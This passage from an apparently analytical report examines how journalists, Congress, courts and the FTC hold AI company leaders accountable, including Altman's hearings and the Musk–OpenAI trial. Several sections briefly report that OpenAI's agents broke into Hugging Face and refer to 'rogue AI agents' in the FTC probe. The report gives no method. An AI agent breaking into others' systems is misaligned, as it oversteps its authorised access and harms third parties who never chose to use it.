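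More recent studies have found more cautious coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023, which found the reporting more critical than people had assumed. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading US dailies were generally cautious and focused on current uses of AI rather than speculative futures. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their tools. This is relevant to access journalism because it suggests that including even one outside source may change a story. Another possible explanation is that reporters skip outside sources when the news is trivial and cheerful.

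*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language coverage of AI in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It used two AI models to infer the moral of each of 8,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed or exploitation, and less often about progress or cooperation.

They then checked whether this reflected worry about AI in particular or gloomier news in general, by comparing these articles with 4,000 others that had turned up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI. The table shows the estimated chance that an article was negative.

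| Region | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American outlets were more negative about AI than outlets elsewhere, but less negative about AI than about other subjects. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5. The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since an article that warns readers about a real danger will sound negative. Their data end two years before the events of summer 2026.

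*OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a report by Carma, a company that sells media monitoring, has the most recent figures. It covers 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets across 37 markets. Carma rated 57% of the coverage as positive, and 69% of the coverage of AI investment. Altman got 33% of the attention paid to AI leaders, Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%. If reporters should cover leaders in proportion to what they have to answer for, Anthropic probably received too little scrutiny that year.

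Tone may be the wrong measure of accountability, because even when an article about a product launch is sceptical, the company has chosen the subject and the day. Carma found that positive coverage rose around launches, conferences and big investments, then faded, which suggests that companies still largely set the timetable. None of these newer studies repeats the 2018 count of articles that follow industry announcements. Repeating that count would reveal more about the independence of the press than measuring tone again.

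### Repeating what the chief executive said

In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) uses the title phrase for the least independent kind of article, one that repeats an executive's claims "with absolutely no context, correction, or challenge whatsoever". He jokes that the reporter must never mention earlier claims that turned out to be wrong. One of his examples is a TechRadar headline about Altman's prediction that "Artificial Superintelligence (AGI)" would arrive this year. The headline also confuses superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI).

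Bode is right that this is common and easy to fix. A reporter covering Musk's latest forecast could add one sentence: "In 2024 Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year." But a plain report of a forecast can be useful later. Redwood Research could check Amodei's prediction about code only because his words were on record.

Bode applied the same criticism to warnings about extinction in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), complaining that the press had treated Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as a revelation when Coxon offered no evidence. He argued that talk of doomsday helps companies exaggerate what their software can do and distracts from pollution, harm to workers and corruption. David Sacks made the same point about evidence, but Bode also attributes to Coxon the belief that software has become sentient. Coxon's argument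 doesn't depend on sentience, because a system can be dangerous without being conscious, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer.

Marcus makes a more specific complaint about "Hard Fork", the New York Times podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton hosted. He writes that when they interviewed Amodei in early 2025, they never asked about the forecast he made in 2023, and that Roose repeated Amodei's latest estimate of a couple of years almost as fact. Marcus wants podcasters to look up a guest's old predictions, which is good advice. Dwarkesh Patel did this with Amodei in February 2026. Marcus isn't neutral, since he includes himself among the sceptics he says the Times neglected. He also exempts the paper's news reporters from his criticism and praises their work on OpenAI and self-driving cars.

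The Columbia Journalism Review criticizes shows made "by and for the AI insiders". The hosts of *All-In* are venture capitalists, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has put billions into AI companies, produces its own show. Three days after Coxon resigned, *All-In* released an episode titled "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?", in which one host asked whether Coxon was "a rogue agent". Patel discussed the Hugging Face breach mainly as a technical achievement, comparing the agents' coordination to that of the army Philip II of Macedon built.

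The criticism of *All-In* is stronger than the criticism of Patel. Speculating that a critic belongs to a plot is a way to avoid the criticism, and the hosts' investments give them a motive to do that. Patel's explanation of how the agents coordinated is useful, because a legislator who doesn't understand it can't ask OpenAI good questions. But Patel left out the question of who should answer for the breach, and listeners who rely only on that show wouldn't hear it.

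### Do leaders' feelings distract from regulation?

Altman gave a round of interviews in autumn 2026, including one to CNBC on 29 September. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that this kind of attention suits the companies, because while the public is discussing an executive's opinions and moral character, it isn't discussing how to regulate the business.

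Tucker Carlson's interview with Sam Altman, which led to a headline about Altman's sleep, supports the argument. When an interviewer has only an hour, asking how Altman feels leaves less time to ask what a law should require.

It is harder to show that coverage of personalities prevents regulation. Public concern was high that autumn. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Congress also had plenty of other reasons for not acting. Character still matters when so much depends on voluntary promises, because promises from dishonest people are unreliable. Interviewers could respect Aronoff's point by following each question about feelings with one about policy. For example, they could ask, "You say you worry about this. Which bill would you support, and has your company lobbied against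 it?"

### The case that journalists underrated AI

Roose has argued that journalists and the public were instead underestimating AI. In March 2025 he wrote that what was happening was "bigger than most people understand". Newton had already warned that sceptics were playing down what AI could do, and Ezra Klein of The New York Times reported that people in AI labs and government kept telling him AGI was close.

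Read disagreed in his interview with the Columbia Journalism Review. He said the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were already believers, and that hostile replies on social media might give Roose a distorted picture. He also argued that AGI has no agreed definition, and that journalists who announce its arrival help companies raise money and "become part of the industry."

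Events since then have mostly supported Roose about the technology. Todd found that nearly everyone except the company leaders had underestimated AI progress. A reporter who dismissed the leaders' forecasts in early 2025 would have given readers a worse picture than one who took them seriously. Read's advice about definitions is still good too.

But Roose could be right about AI and still have questioned Amodei too gently. If powerful AI is a few years away, the companies building it deserve harder questions about safety.

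Roose and Newton now describe their approach as "AI realism". In October 2026 they launched a twice-weekly podcast with NPR, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). They said sceptics such as Marcus and investors who want AI to advance as fast as possible were both partly serving their own interests. They also said they would take warnings from lab employees seriously but had always resisted being "doomer journalists", because constant panic can leave people hopeless. Their second episode featured two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, which suggests they aren't relying only on guests the companies would choose.

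### Conflicts of interest

Newton's boyfriend works at Anthropic. Marcus objected that the Times let Newton interview Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, only weeks after this became public, and that it took Newton's word that the relationship wouldn't influence him. Disclosure helps listeners take the relationship into account, but they can't tell whether an interviewer left out a question because of it. The Times could have avoided the problem by having Roose do that interview alone.

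Thompson runs The Atlantic's business, including its relationship with OpenAI, and also hosts a podcast called "The Most Interesting Thing in AI". Tani (2026), in *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, reported that the show had been a source of friction at the magazine. Publishers normally separate the people who negotiate with companies from the people who question them, so that neither job affects the other, but Thompson does some of both.

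A month earlier, Thompson had discussed the OpenAI deal and his own sponsored podcasts and videos in *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, an episode of Channels with Peter Kafka. The Atlantic is profitable and has 1.6 million subscribers, so OpenAI probably couldn't harm it much by ending the deal. But listeners to an interview with an AI executive should hear that the host's magazine has a contract with an AI company. Vox Media, which distributes Kafka's show, has one too. So many publishers are signing deals that a short disclosure at the start of each interview is more realistic than expecting every interviewer to be free of conflicts.

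### Philanthropic funding and the Tarbell Center

Donors pay for some AI reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, trains reporters and supports them while they work in newsrooms. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

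There is a good case for this kind of funding. J. Scott Brennen, who led the 2018 Oxford study, pointed out that news organisations had been cutting specialist science and technology reporters. A general reporter with only an afternoon to write a story will find it hard to challenge a system card. If publishers won't pay for specialists, the choice may be between specialists funded by the AI industry and none at all.

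The main objection is that donors can influence coverage by choosing which reporters and subjects to support, without asking anyone to change a word. Their choices can lead to more stories about catastrophic risk and fewer about copyright or working conditions. People who suspect, as David Sacks does, that wealthy groups are organising the warnings about AI will see such grants as confirmation. Moskovitz's investment may also make readers wonder whether reporters with Tarbell support would be as hard on Anthropic as on OpenAI.

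The 2025 workshop in Washington, which Tarbell hosted with the safety research group FAR.AI, gives some support to both sides. Much of the programme concerned AGI, misalignment and biological weapons, and the speakers included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. But it also included sessions on jobs, export controls and state law, and the final discussion paired Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, with Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy under President Trump.

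Newsroom editors, not donors, decide what to publish. That is a real safeguard, but the money may still change the mix of stories. Researchers could test this by comparing the subjects and targets of stories by Tarbell-supported reporters with those of stories by their colleagues at the same outlets. In the meantime, newsrooms can name Tarbell and its relevant funders on the stories they support, and readers can be as suspicious of a donor's interests as of a sponsor's.

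## Questions under oath: hearings and trials

A reporter can interview an executive only if the executive agrees. Congress and the courts can order people to appear and can punish a witness who lies. Each senator usually gets a few minutes to ask questions in a Senate hearing, while a lawyer in a federal lawsuit can normally question a witness for up to seven hours before the trial.

### How a hearing works

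Most witnesses at congressional hearings come because a committee invited them. They can say no, as Sam Altman did in September 2026, but the committee can then issue a subpoena. Defying a subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, but the full House or Senate normally has to vote to refer the case, and the Justice Department has to agree to prosecute. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to President Trump, each served about four months in prison in 2024 for defying House subpoenas.

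The majority party generally controls a committee's subpoenas. Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026), so from January they will decide whether to summon AI executives.

A witness usually submits a written statement and reads a shorter one aloud. Committee members then take turns asking questions, typically for five minutes each in the House. Senate committees set their own limits. Some committees swear in every witness and others rarely do. After the hearing, members can send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing.

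Prosecutors rarely charge anyone with lying to Congress, and the Supreme Court made perjury harder to prove in 1973. A lawyer had asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The court overturned his conviction because a literally true answer isn't perjury, even if it misleads. It said the questioner has to press for a direct answer, which congressional hearings leave little time to do.

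### Why senators ask few follow-up questions

Altman first testified to Congress as head of OpenAI on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. The official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists 13 senators as present. At seven minutes each, one round of questions would last 91 minutes, or about half an hour per witness, including the senators' own speeches.

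Senator Chris Coons asked whether it would be more effective to give models a set of values than to train them against each kind of harmful content. Altman began by explaining why OpenAI releases models at all. Coons interrupted twice, pointing out that he had only two and a half minutes left, before Altman addressed the question. Altman may not have been stalling, but a long answer uses up the questioner's time whether or not the witness intends it to.

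Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to commit not to train models on musicians' copyrighted work without their consent. She had named Jukebox, an OpenAI music generator, and Altman replied that it was a research release, not a product. Blackburn brought up Napster, the file-sharing service, which she said had cost artists a lot of money. Altman said that Jukebox got little use, and she moved on to the copyright office and then to privacy until her time ran out. Altman said that creators should have control over their work and benefit from the technology, but he neither agreed to the commitment nor refused it.

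Senator Lindsey Graham got more out of his seven minutes by asking questions that could be answered in a word or two. Altman agreed that powerful AI tools should require a licence and that an agency should be able to revoke it. Montgomery tried to explain IBM's more complicated view, and Graham kept interrupting until it was clear that IBM did not want a new agency. This approach works well for finding out a witness's position, but it is unfair to a witness whose honest answer needs more explanation.

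The best follow-up of the hearing came from another witness, Marcus. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that he "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal let Altman try again. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he didn't describe any.

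Committees can fix some of this. In the 2019 impeachment hearings, the House Intelligence Committee gave each party 45 minutes at the start, and staff lawyers asked many of the questions. A committee could question one AI executive the same way, but most members would have to give up some of their time on television.

### What Altman told Congress about licensing

In 2023 Altman suggested licensing in his opening statement. Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman first proposed an agency that would license work on AI "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts.

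Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't remember large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. But Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described the plea as "a smart maneuver", because a company that expects regulation can help shape it by welcoming it.

Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releases would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The hearing was about competition with China, and Fortune (2025) reported that the senators were largely friendly and pushed back little. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with his message, that he took a similar one to Washington in June 2026.

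| Date | Setting | What Altman wanted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate hearing, under oath | An agency to license developers of the most capable models, with power to revoke the licence; tests before release; independent audits |
| May 2025 | Senate hearing | No requirement for government approval before release; rules that don't slow American companies down |
| June 2026 | Lobbying in Washington | No approval requirement; more money and more scientists for testing at the Commerce Department |

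Altman still supported testing in 2026, but he no longer wanted the government to be able to block a release because of a bad result. Days before his visit, Trump had signed an order asking companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release. The testing was voluntary, and Altman was in effect asking Congress to keep it that way.

Altman's main public explanation in 2025 was that badly designed rules would slow the United States down. That concern is real but doesn't explain his change of position, because China was also developing AI in 2023. Graham had raised the subject of China at the hearing, and Altman replied that some set of controls should have global effect.

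Altman has a better defence. He told Senator Mazie Hirono in 2023 that licensing was for systems approaching AGI, not for "what these models are capable of today", so he could argue that the time for it hasn't come. But in 2025 he said that AGI would probably arrive before Trump leaves office in January 2029, which would mean the time is close.

Altman is entitled to change his mind, and he may have concluded that a government agency would be too slow or too easy for politicians to abuse. A useful question would be: "In 2023 you told the Senate that an agency should be able to take away a developer's licence. What have you learned since then that changed your mind?" His position may be shifting again, since he was among the executives calling for more government oversight in September 2026.

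### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023. He said that AI could already help with some of the steps in making a biological weapon, but not all. Extrapolating from progress so far, he saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years it would be able to help with the remaining steps and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks.

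Amodei's forecast had a deadline of July 2026 at the latest, but it would be hard to score because he predicted a risk, and the absence of an attack doesn't prove him wrong. The closest thing to a test came in May 2025, when his own company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. It added them because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, although it had not shown that the model would. A senator could have made the forecast much easier to judge by asking what experiment would show that AI had filled in the missing pieces, and who should run it.

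### Questions in writing

Four senators sent Altman questions for the record after his 2023 hearing. His answers fill about 11 pages of the printed volume, published the following year. Written answers like these get little attention, but they can contain details that a witness wouldn't remember on the spot.

Members of Congress can also question a company by letter, without holding a hearing. The five senators who wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 about its 20% computing pledge also asked whether it would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. They set a deadline of 13 August, and OpenAI replied on 31 July. The next day Altman announced that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to that model. The agreement followed at the end of August.

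It is unclear how much credit the senators deserve, because talks with the institute may already have been under way. But their letter did get OpenAI to put its position on the record, which let readers see that the company was describing its computing pledge more loosely than before. An interviewer would have struggled to catch that change during a conversation.

The disadvantages of written questions are that lawyers can draft every sentence of the answer and that a follow-up takes weeks. On 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Altman about cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI answered on 31 August. Two days later Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he had asked for. He could identify exactly what was missing, but a letter from one member of Congress can't force a company to supply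 it.

### How a lawsuit gets behind the answers

Each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Lawyers can also take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath outside court. The standard federal limit is one day of seven hours, 60 times the seven minutes each senator had to question all three witnesses in 2023. Witnesses generally have to answer unless doing so would reveal privileged information, such as legal advice. By trial, a good lawyer often knows the answer to a question and can use an email to challenge a witness who answers differently.

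Elon Musk's case against OpenAI is the best example involving AI company leaders. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning the company's charitable mission to enrich themselves. The Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the judge dismissed three of Musk's claims, including two for racketeering, and let OpenAI pursue claims against him over an allegedly sham bid to buy the company.

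The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and included 11 days of testimony and arguments. Musk testified on three of them and sometimes lost his temper, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers used private texts and emails to argue that he had wanted control and had initially supported creating a for-profit business (Michigan Public, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Musk, who had originally pledged $1 billion, also testified that he had given OpenAI about $38 million.

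Musk complained that the questions put to him were "designed to trick me essentially", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He had a point, because a lawyer conducting a cross-examination is trying to win and may demand a yes or no that leaves out important context. The witness's own lawyer can ask for that context afterwards, whereas an executive whom a newspaper quotes out of context isn't guaranteed a chance to supply it.

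The rules of evidence also keep out material that a reporter could raise. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to bring up the New Yorker investigation of Altman, the judge quickly stopped him, Tech Brew reported. Molo had to rely on witnesses and documents instead.

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Near the end of his turn in the 2023 hearing, Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said no, that he was paid enough for health insurance, and that "I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy asked, "Really?" and, when Altman said yes, joked that Altman needed a lawyer.

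Altman confirmed at the trial that he held an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo used Altman's Senate answer to attack his honesty. Altman's lawyers responded with a brief accusing Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

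Altman's 2023 answer was probably not perjury. A person with an interest in a fund that owns shares can say, fairly literally, that he has no shares himself, and Bronston went free after a more misleading answer. Altman also doesn't seem to have hidden the stake from everyone. Rude Vulture reported that a witness at the trial said OpenAI's website had mentioned it for as long as the witness could remember. But Kennedy had asked about money, and a listener would have concluded that Altman would gain nothing if OpenAI's value rose. Kennedy could have prevented this by asking, "Do you have any financial interest in OpenAI, directly or through a fund?"

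The trial also drew attention to other leaders' finances. Brockman disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion and financial ties to Altman. Four days after Reuters reported this, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about possible conflicts between his investments and his job. Several Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*.

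OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his ties to other companies. Taylor joined the board after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, so he had little firsthand knowledge of what Altman had told the previous directors.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

At the trial, several of Altman's former colleagues gave more detail on why OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. Helen Toner, a former director, said the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than on any single cause (Click2Houston, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, confirmed under oath that he had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati said in video testimony that Altman did not always tell the truth.

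Reporters had already described Sutskever's memo, and his testimony confirmed that he wrote it, but not that it was accurate. Murati and Sutskever have each since founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI, and Sutskever has said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Still, it is striking that several senior colleagues were willing to say this under oath.

Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. The question made headlines, but it was a poor way to find out whether he was, because an honest person and a liar would give the same answer.

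Molo did better when he listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman had lied to them or misled them, and asked Altman whether he agreed. Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He insisted that his dismissal resulted from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Both sides have now given conflicting explanations under oath.

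### Who could dismiss him now

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, oversees the company that makes ChatGPT, and Altman is chief executive of both. Molo asked whether Altman could fire himself from the company if he misbehaved. Altman resisted at first but eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

The question was partly a trick, since removing a chief executive is normally a job for the board. But it exposed a weakness in OpenAI's structure, because the staff who would gather evidence for the foundation's board also report to Altman. He had also testified that he agreed to return in 2023 only if the old directors, who had challenged him, left and a new board came in that "would work with me". That precedent could deter current directors from challenging him.

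Altman had told Tucker Carlson in 2025 that he was the person to hold accountable for ChatGPT's moral rules, and that the board could overrule him. Molo's question shows why an interviewer should also ask who could realistically make the board overrule him.

### What the court did not decide

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims unanimously. They found he had sued too late, as Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it.

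The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). The court therefore never decided:

- whether the founders' early messages to Musk created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use his donations for a charitable purpose;
- whether Altman and Brockman broke that duty, or any promise to Musk, by building a for-profit business;
- whether they unlawfully enriched themselves.

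The jury also made no finding about whether Altman was honest, even though the lawyers had spent hours on it. OpenAI can accurately say that it won, but not that the jury cleared Altman of lying or of misusing a charity. Musk was equally wrong to write on X after the verdict that there is "no question" that the two men stole a charity.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* reports that Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, told The Wall Street Journal such appeals are very rarely possible because time limits are usually clear rules. Time limits exist because memories fade and people need to know when they are safe from a lawsuit. But in this case, three weeks of testimony about OpenAI's conduct ended in a ruling on whether Musk had sued in time.

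The public still got the testimony, which it would not have had if the two sides had settled or the judge had ruled before trial that Musk had sued too late. But it took Musk, one of the richest people in the world, with a competing company and a personal grudge, to bring the case that far. His lawyers chose questions that would help him win. Most were about what the founders had said to each other years earlier, so the public learned much more about Altman's and Musk's characters than about the safety of OpenAI's current models.

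### Leaders' warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing more advanced models. They argue that five practices are illegal, including the pursuit of superintelligence and the use of AI to improve AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

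Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies heavily on company leaders' public statements. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a news report on the hearing where he warned about biological weapons. Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe might be uninsurable is quoted from an amended stock market filing made two days before the plaintiffs sued.

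This is a clever use of the record. Plaintiffs usually have to pay experts to show that a product is dangerous, while the manufacturer's experts say it isn't. Here the companies would have to argue against their own chief executives. Courts generally exclude secondhand statements but make an exception for what an opposing party has said, so much of this material could probably be used at trial.

Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. Altman wrote his warning about superhuman AI in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, so OpenAI can say he wasn't speaking for it. Other statements are guesses about the future, which show that leaders take the danger seriously but not that any particular practice breaks the law.

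The plaintiffs also face legal obstacles that quotations cannot overcome. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can ask for a court order under this law but not for damages, and only if they have lost money or property themselves. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an advocacy group can qualify by spending its resources to counter the practice. Even so, California judges can decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and a request to freeze an entire industry's research looks like such a case. The plaintiffs' best answer is that Congress has not acted in the more than three years since Altman's first hearing.

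The day after the plaintiffs sued, Bot Mutiny noted that no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded. If a judge lets the suit go ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand internal documents about risk and question the executives under oath, even if the suit later fails. Unlike Musk's lawyers, they would ask about current models.

### Does the threat of lawsuits make leaders say less?

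If executives' warnings about AI can be used as evidence against them, cautious lawyers will advise them to stop giving such warnings. That would be a loss, because these warnings are among the few things the companies say that go against their commercial interests.

AI company leaders have so far kept talking about the dangers of AI. Musk and Altman still do, although quotations like theirs have circulated for a decade. Leaders also face legal risks if they say too little. Investors can sue over a stock market filing that leaves out an important risk, which is one reason Anthropic's filing was so long. An executive who suddenly stopped mentioning a danger might also have to explain in court why the company had changed its mind.

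Lawsuits may instead make leaders less specific. Admitting "We released this model after our own test showed that it could help make a weapon" could decide a case, while "AI could be catastrophic" gives a plaintiff little to work with because so many people say it. At the 2023 hearing, Altman talked about the risks of AI in general. But when Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company, Altman replied that the question was "beyond my area of legal expertise".

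Statements about slowing down carry a separate risk. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development and his rivals broadly agreed. That same month, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of harming paying subscribers by illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies also face a suit for refusing to stop. An executive asked "Would you pause if your competitors did?" therefore has a good legal reason to be careful. An interviewer can get around this by asking what the company would do alone, or which law it would support, since competitors are generally free to lobby for the same law.

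Lawsuits may have a larger effect on what people inside the companies write down. Musk's trial depended on old emails, texts and memos, and executives at every AI company could see how the lawyers used them. Some will probably put fewer doubts in writing, which would leave fewer documents for courts to order companies to hand over. OpenAI's lawyers at WilmerHale had already delivered their findings on Altman's dismissal orally, though it isn't known whether fear of lawsuits was the reason.

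## Regulators and disclosure laws

Regulators can demand documents and sworn testimony before deciding whether to sue, whereas Elon Musk's lawyers could demand OpenAI's emails only after he had sued. Regulators can also read a company's files before questioning its executives, and follow up with more questions. When Joanna Stern asked Mira Murati whether Sora had learned from YouTube videos, Murati could say she wasn't sure, but a regulator could have required OpenAI to find out.

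The public usually sees little of this until the end, if ever. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union instead require companies to publish certain facts without being asked.

### How a Federal Trade Commission inquiry works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, relies on a general law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't mean to. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

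An AI company that advertised a model as thoroughly tested could be guilty of deception if its own files showed it had skipped the tests. An AI agent that breaks into strangers' computers fits the definition of unfairness better, because the victims never chose to use it. The FTC would still need to show substantial injury to consumers, which could be hard if the victims were companies that quickly repaired the damage.

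A typical investigation goes like this:

1. The commissioners pass a resolution that lets staff compel evidence on a subject.
2. Staff send civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable orders for documents, written answers or testimony. They can send one to anyone likely to have relevant information, including organisations they don't suspect of anything.
3. The recipient negotiates with staff over what to hand over. If they can't agree, it generally has 20 days from receiving the demand to ask the commissioners to quash (cancel) or narrow it. If it still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.
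4. Executives testify under oath in private, with a lawyer present. The FTC must keep the evidence confidential, though it can share it with Congress and other enforcement agencies.
5. The FTC closes the case, settles or sues.

Petitions to quash are generally public, so a company that fights a demand draws attention to the investigation. This gives most companies a good reason to negotiate quietly.

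The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It doesn't need to suspect anyone of wrongdoing, and it can publish the findings as long as it protects trade secrets. A study on social media took almost four years, while one on partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers took about a year.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can get an order forbidding the conduct and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because it was already under a 2012 order. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one, settled for $193,000 in 2024. As far as is publicly known, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is under an FTC order, so the 2026 investigation is more likely to produce restrictions than a large fine.

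### The inquiries of 2023, 2025 and 2026

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Civil investigative demand | 6(b) study orders | Civil investigative demands |
| Confirmed recipients | OpenAI | Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI | OpenAI and Anthropic, with more to follow |
| Subject | False statements about people, and data security | Effects of companion chatbots, especially on children | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy |
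| How the public found out | A leak to The Washington Post | The FTC published the order | A leak to the New York Post, which the FTC confirmed |
| Public result | None known | None known | None known |

The 2023 demand was about 20 pages long. It asked OpenAI how it trained its models, what it did about complaints that ChatGPT had made up damaging claims about real people, and how a software bug had exposed some users' payment details. The public doesn't appear to have learned the answers.

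In its 2025 orders, the FTC asked companies how they make money from companion chatbots, test for harm before and after release, and enforce age limits. The FTC published the questions, so a reporter could ask them of a company that was not among the seven recipients, such as Anthropic.

The 2026 investigation is broader. The FTC opened it that summer and confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Cunningham, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). According to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), it was the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

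A senior official said the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been concerned about the companies before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but that the breach made the issue more urgent. Walker (2026) says in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach in July. If so, the breach can't have been the original reason for the investigation.

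The FTC sent the document demands on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an anonymous source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The combination makes sense because proving deception would require comparing what a company told customers with what its own records showed.

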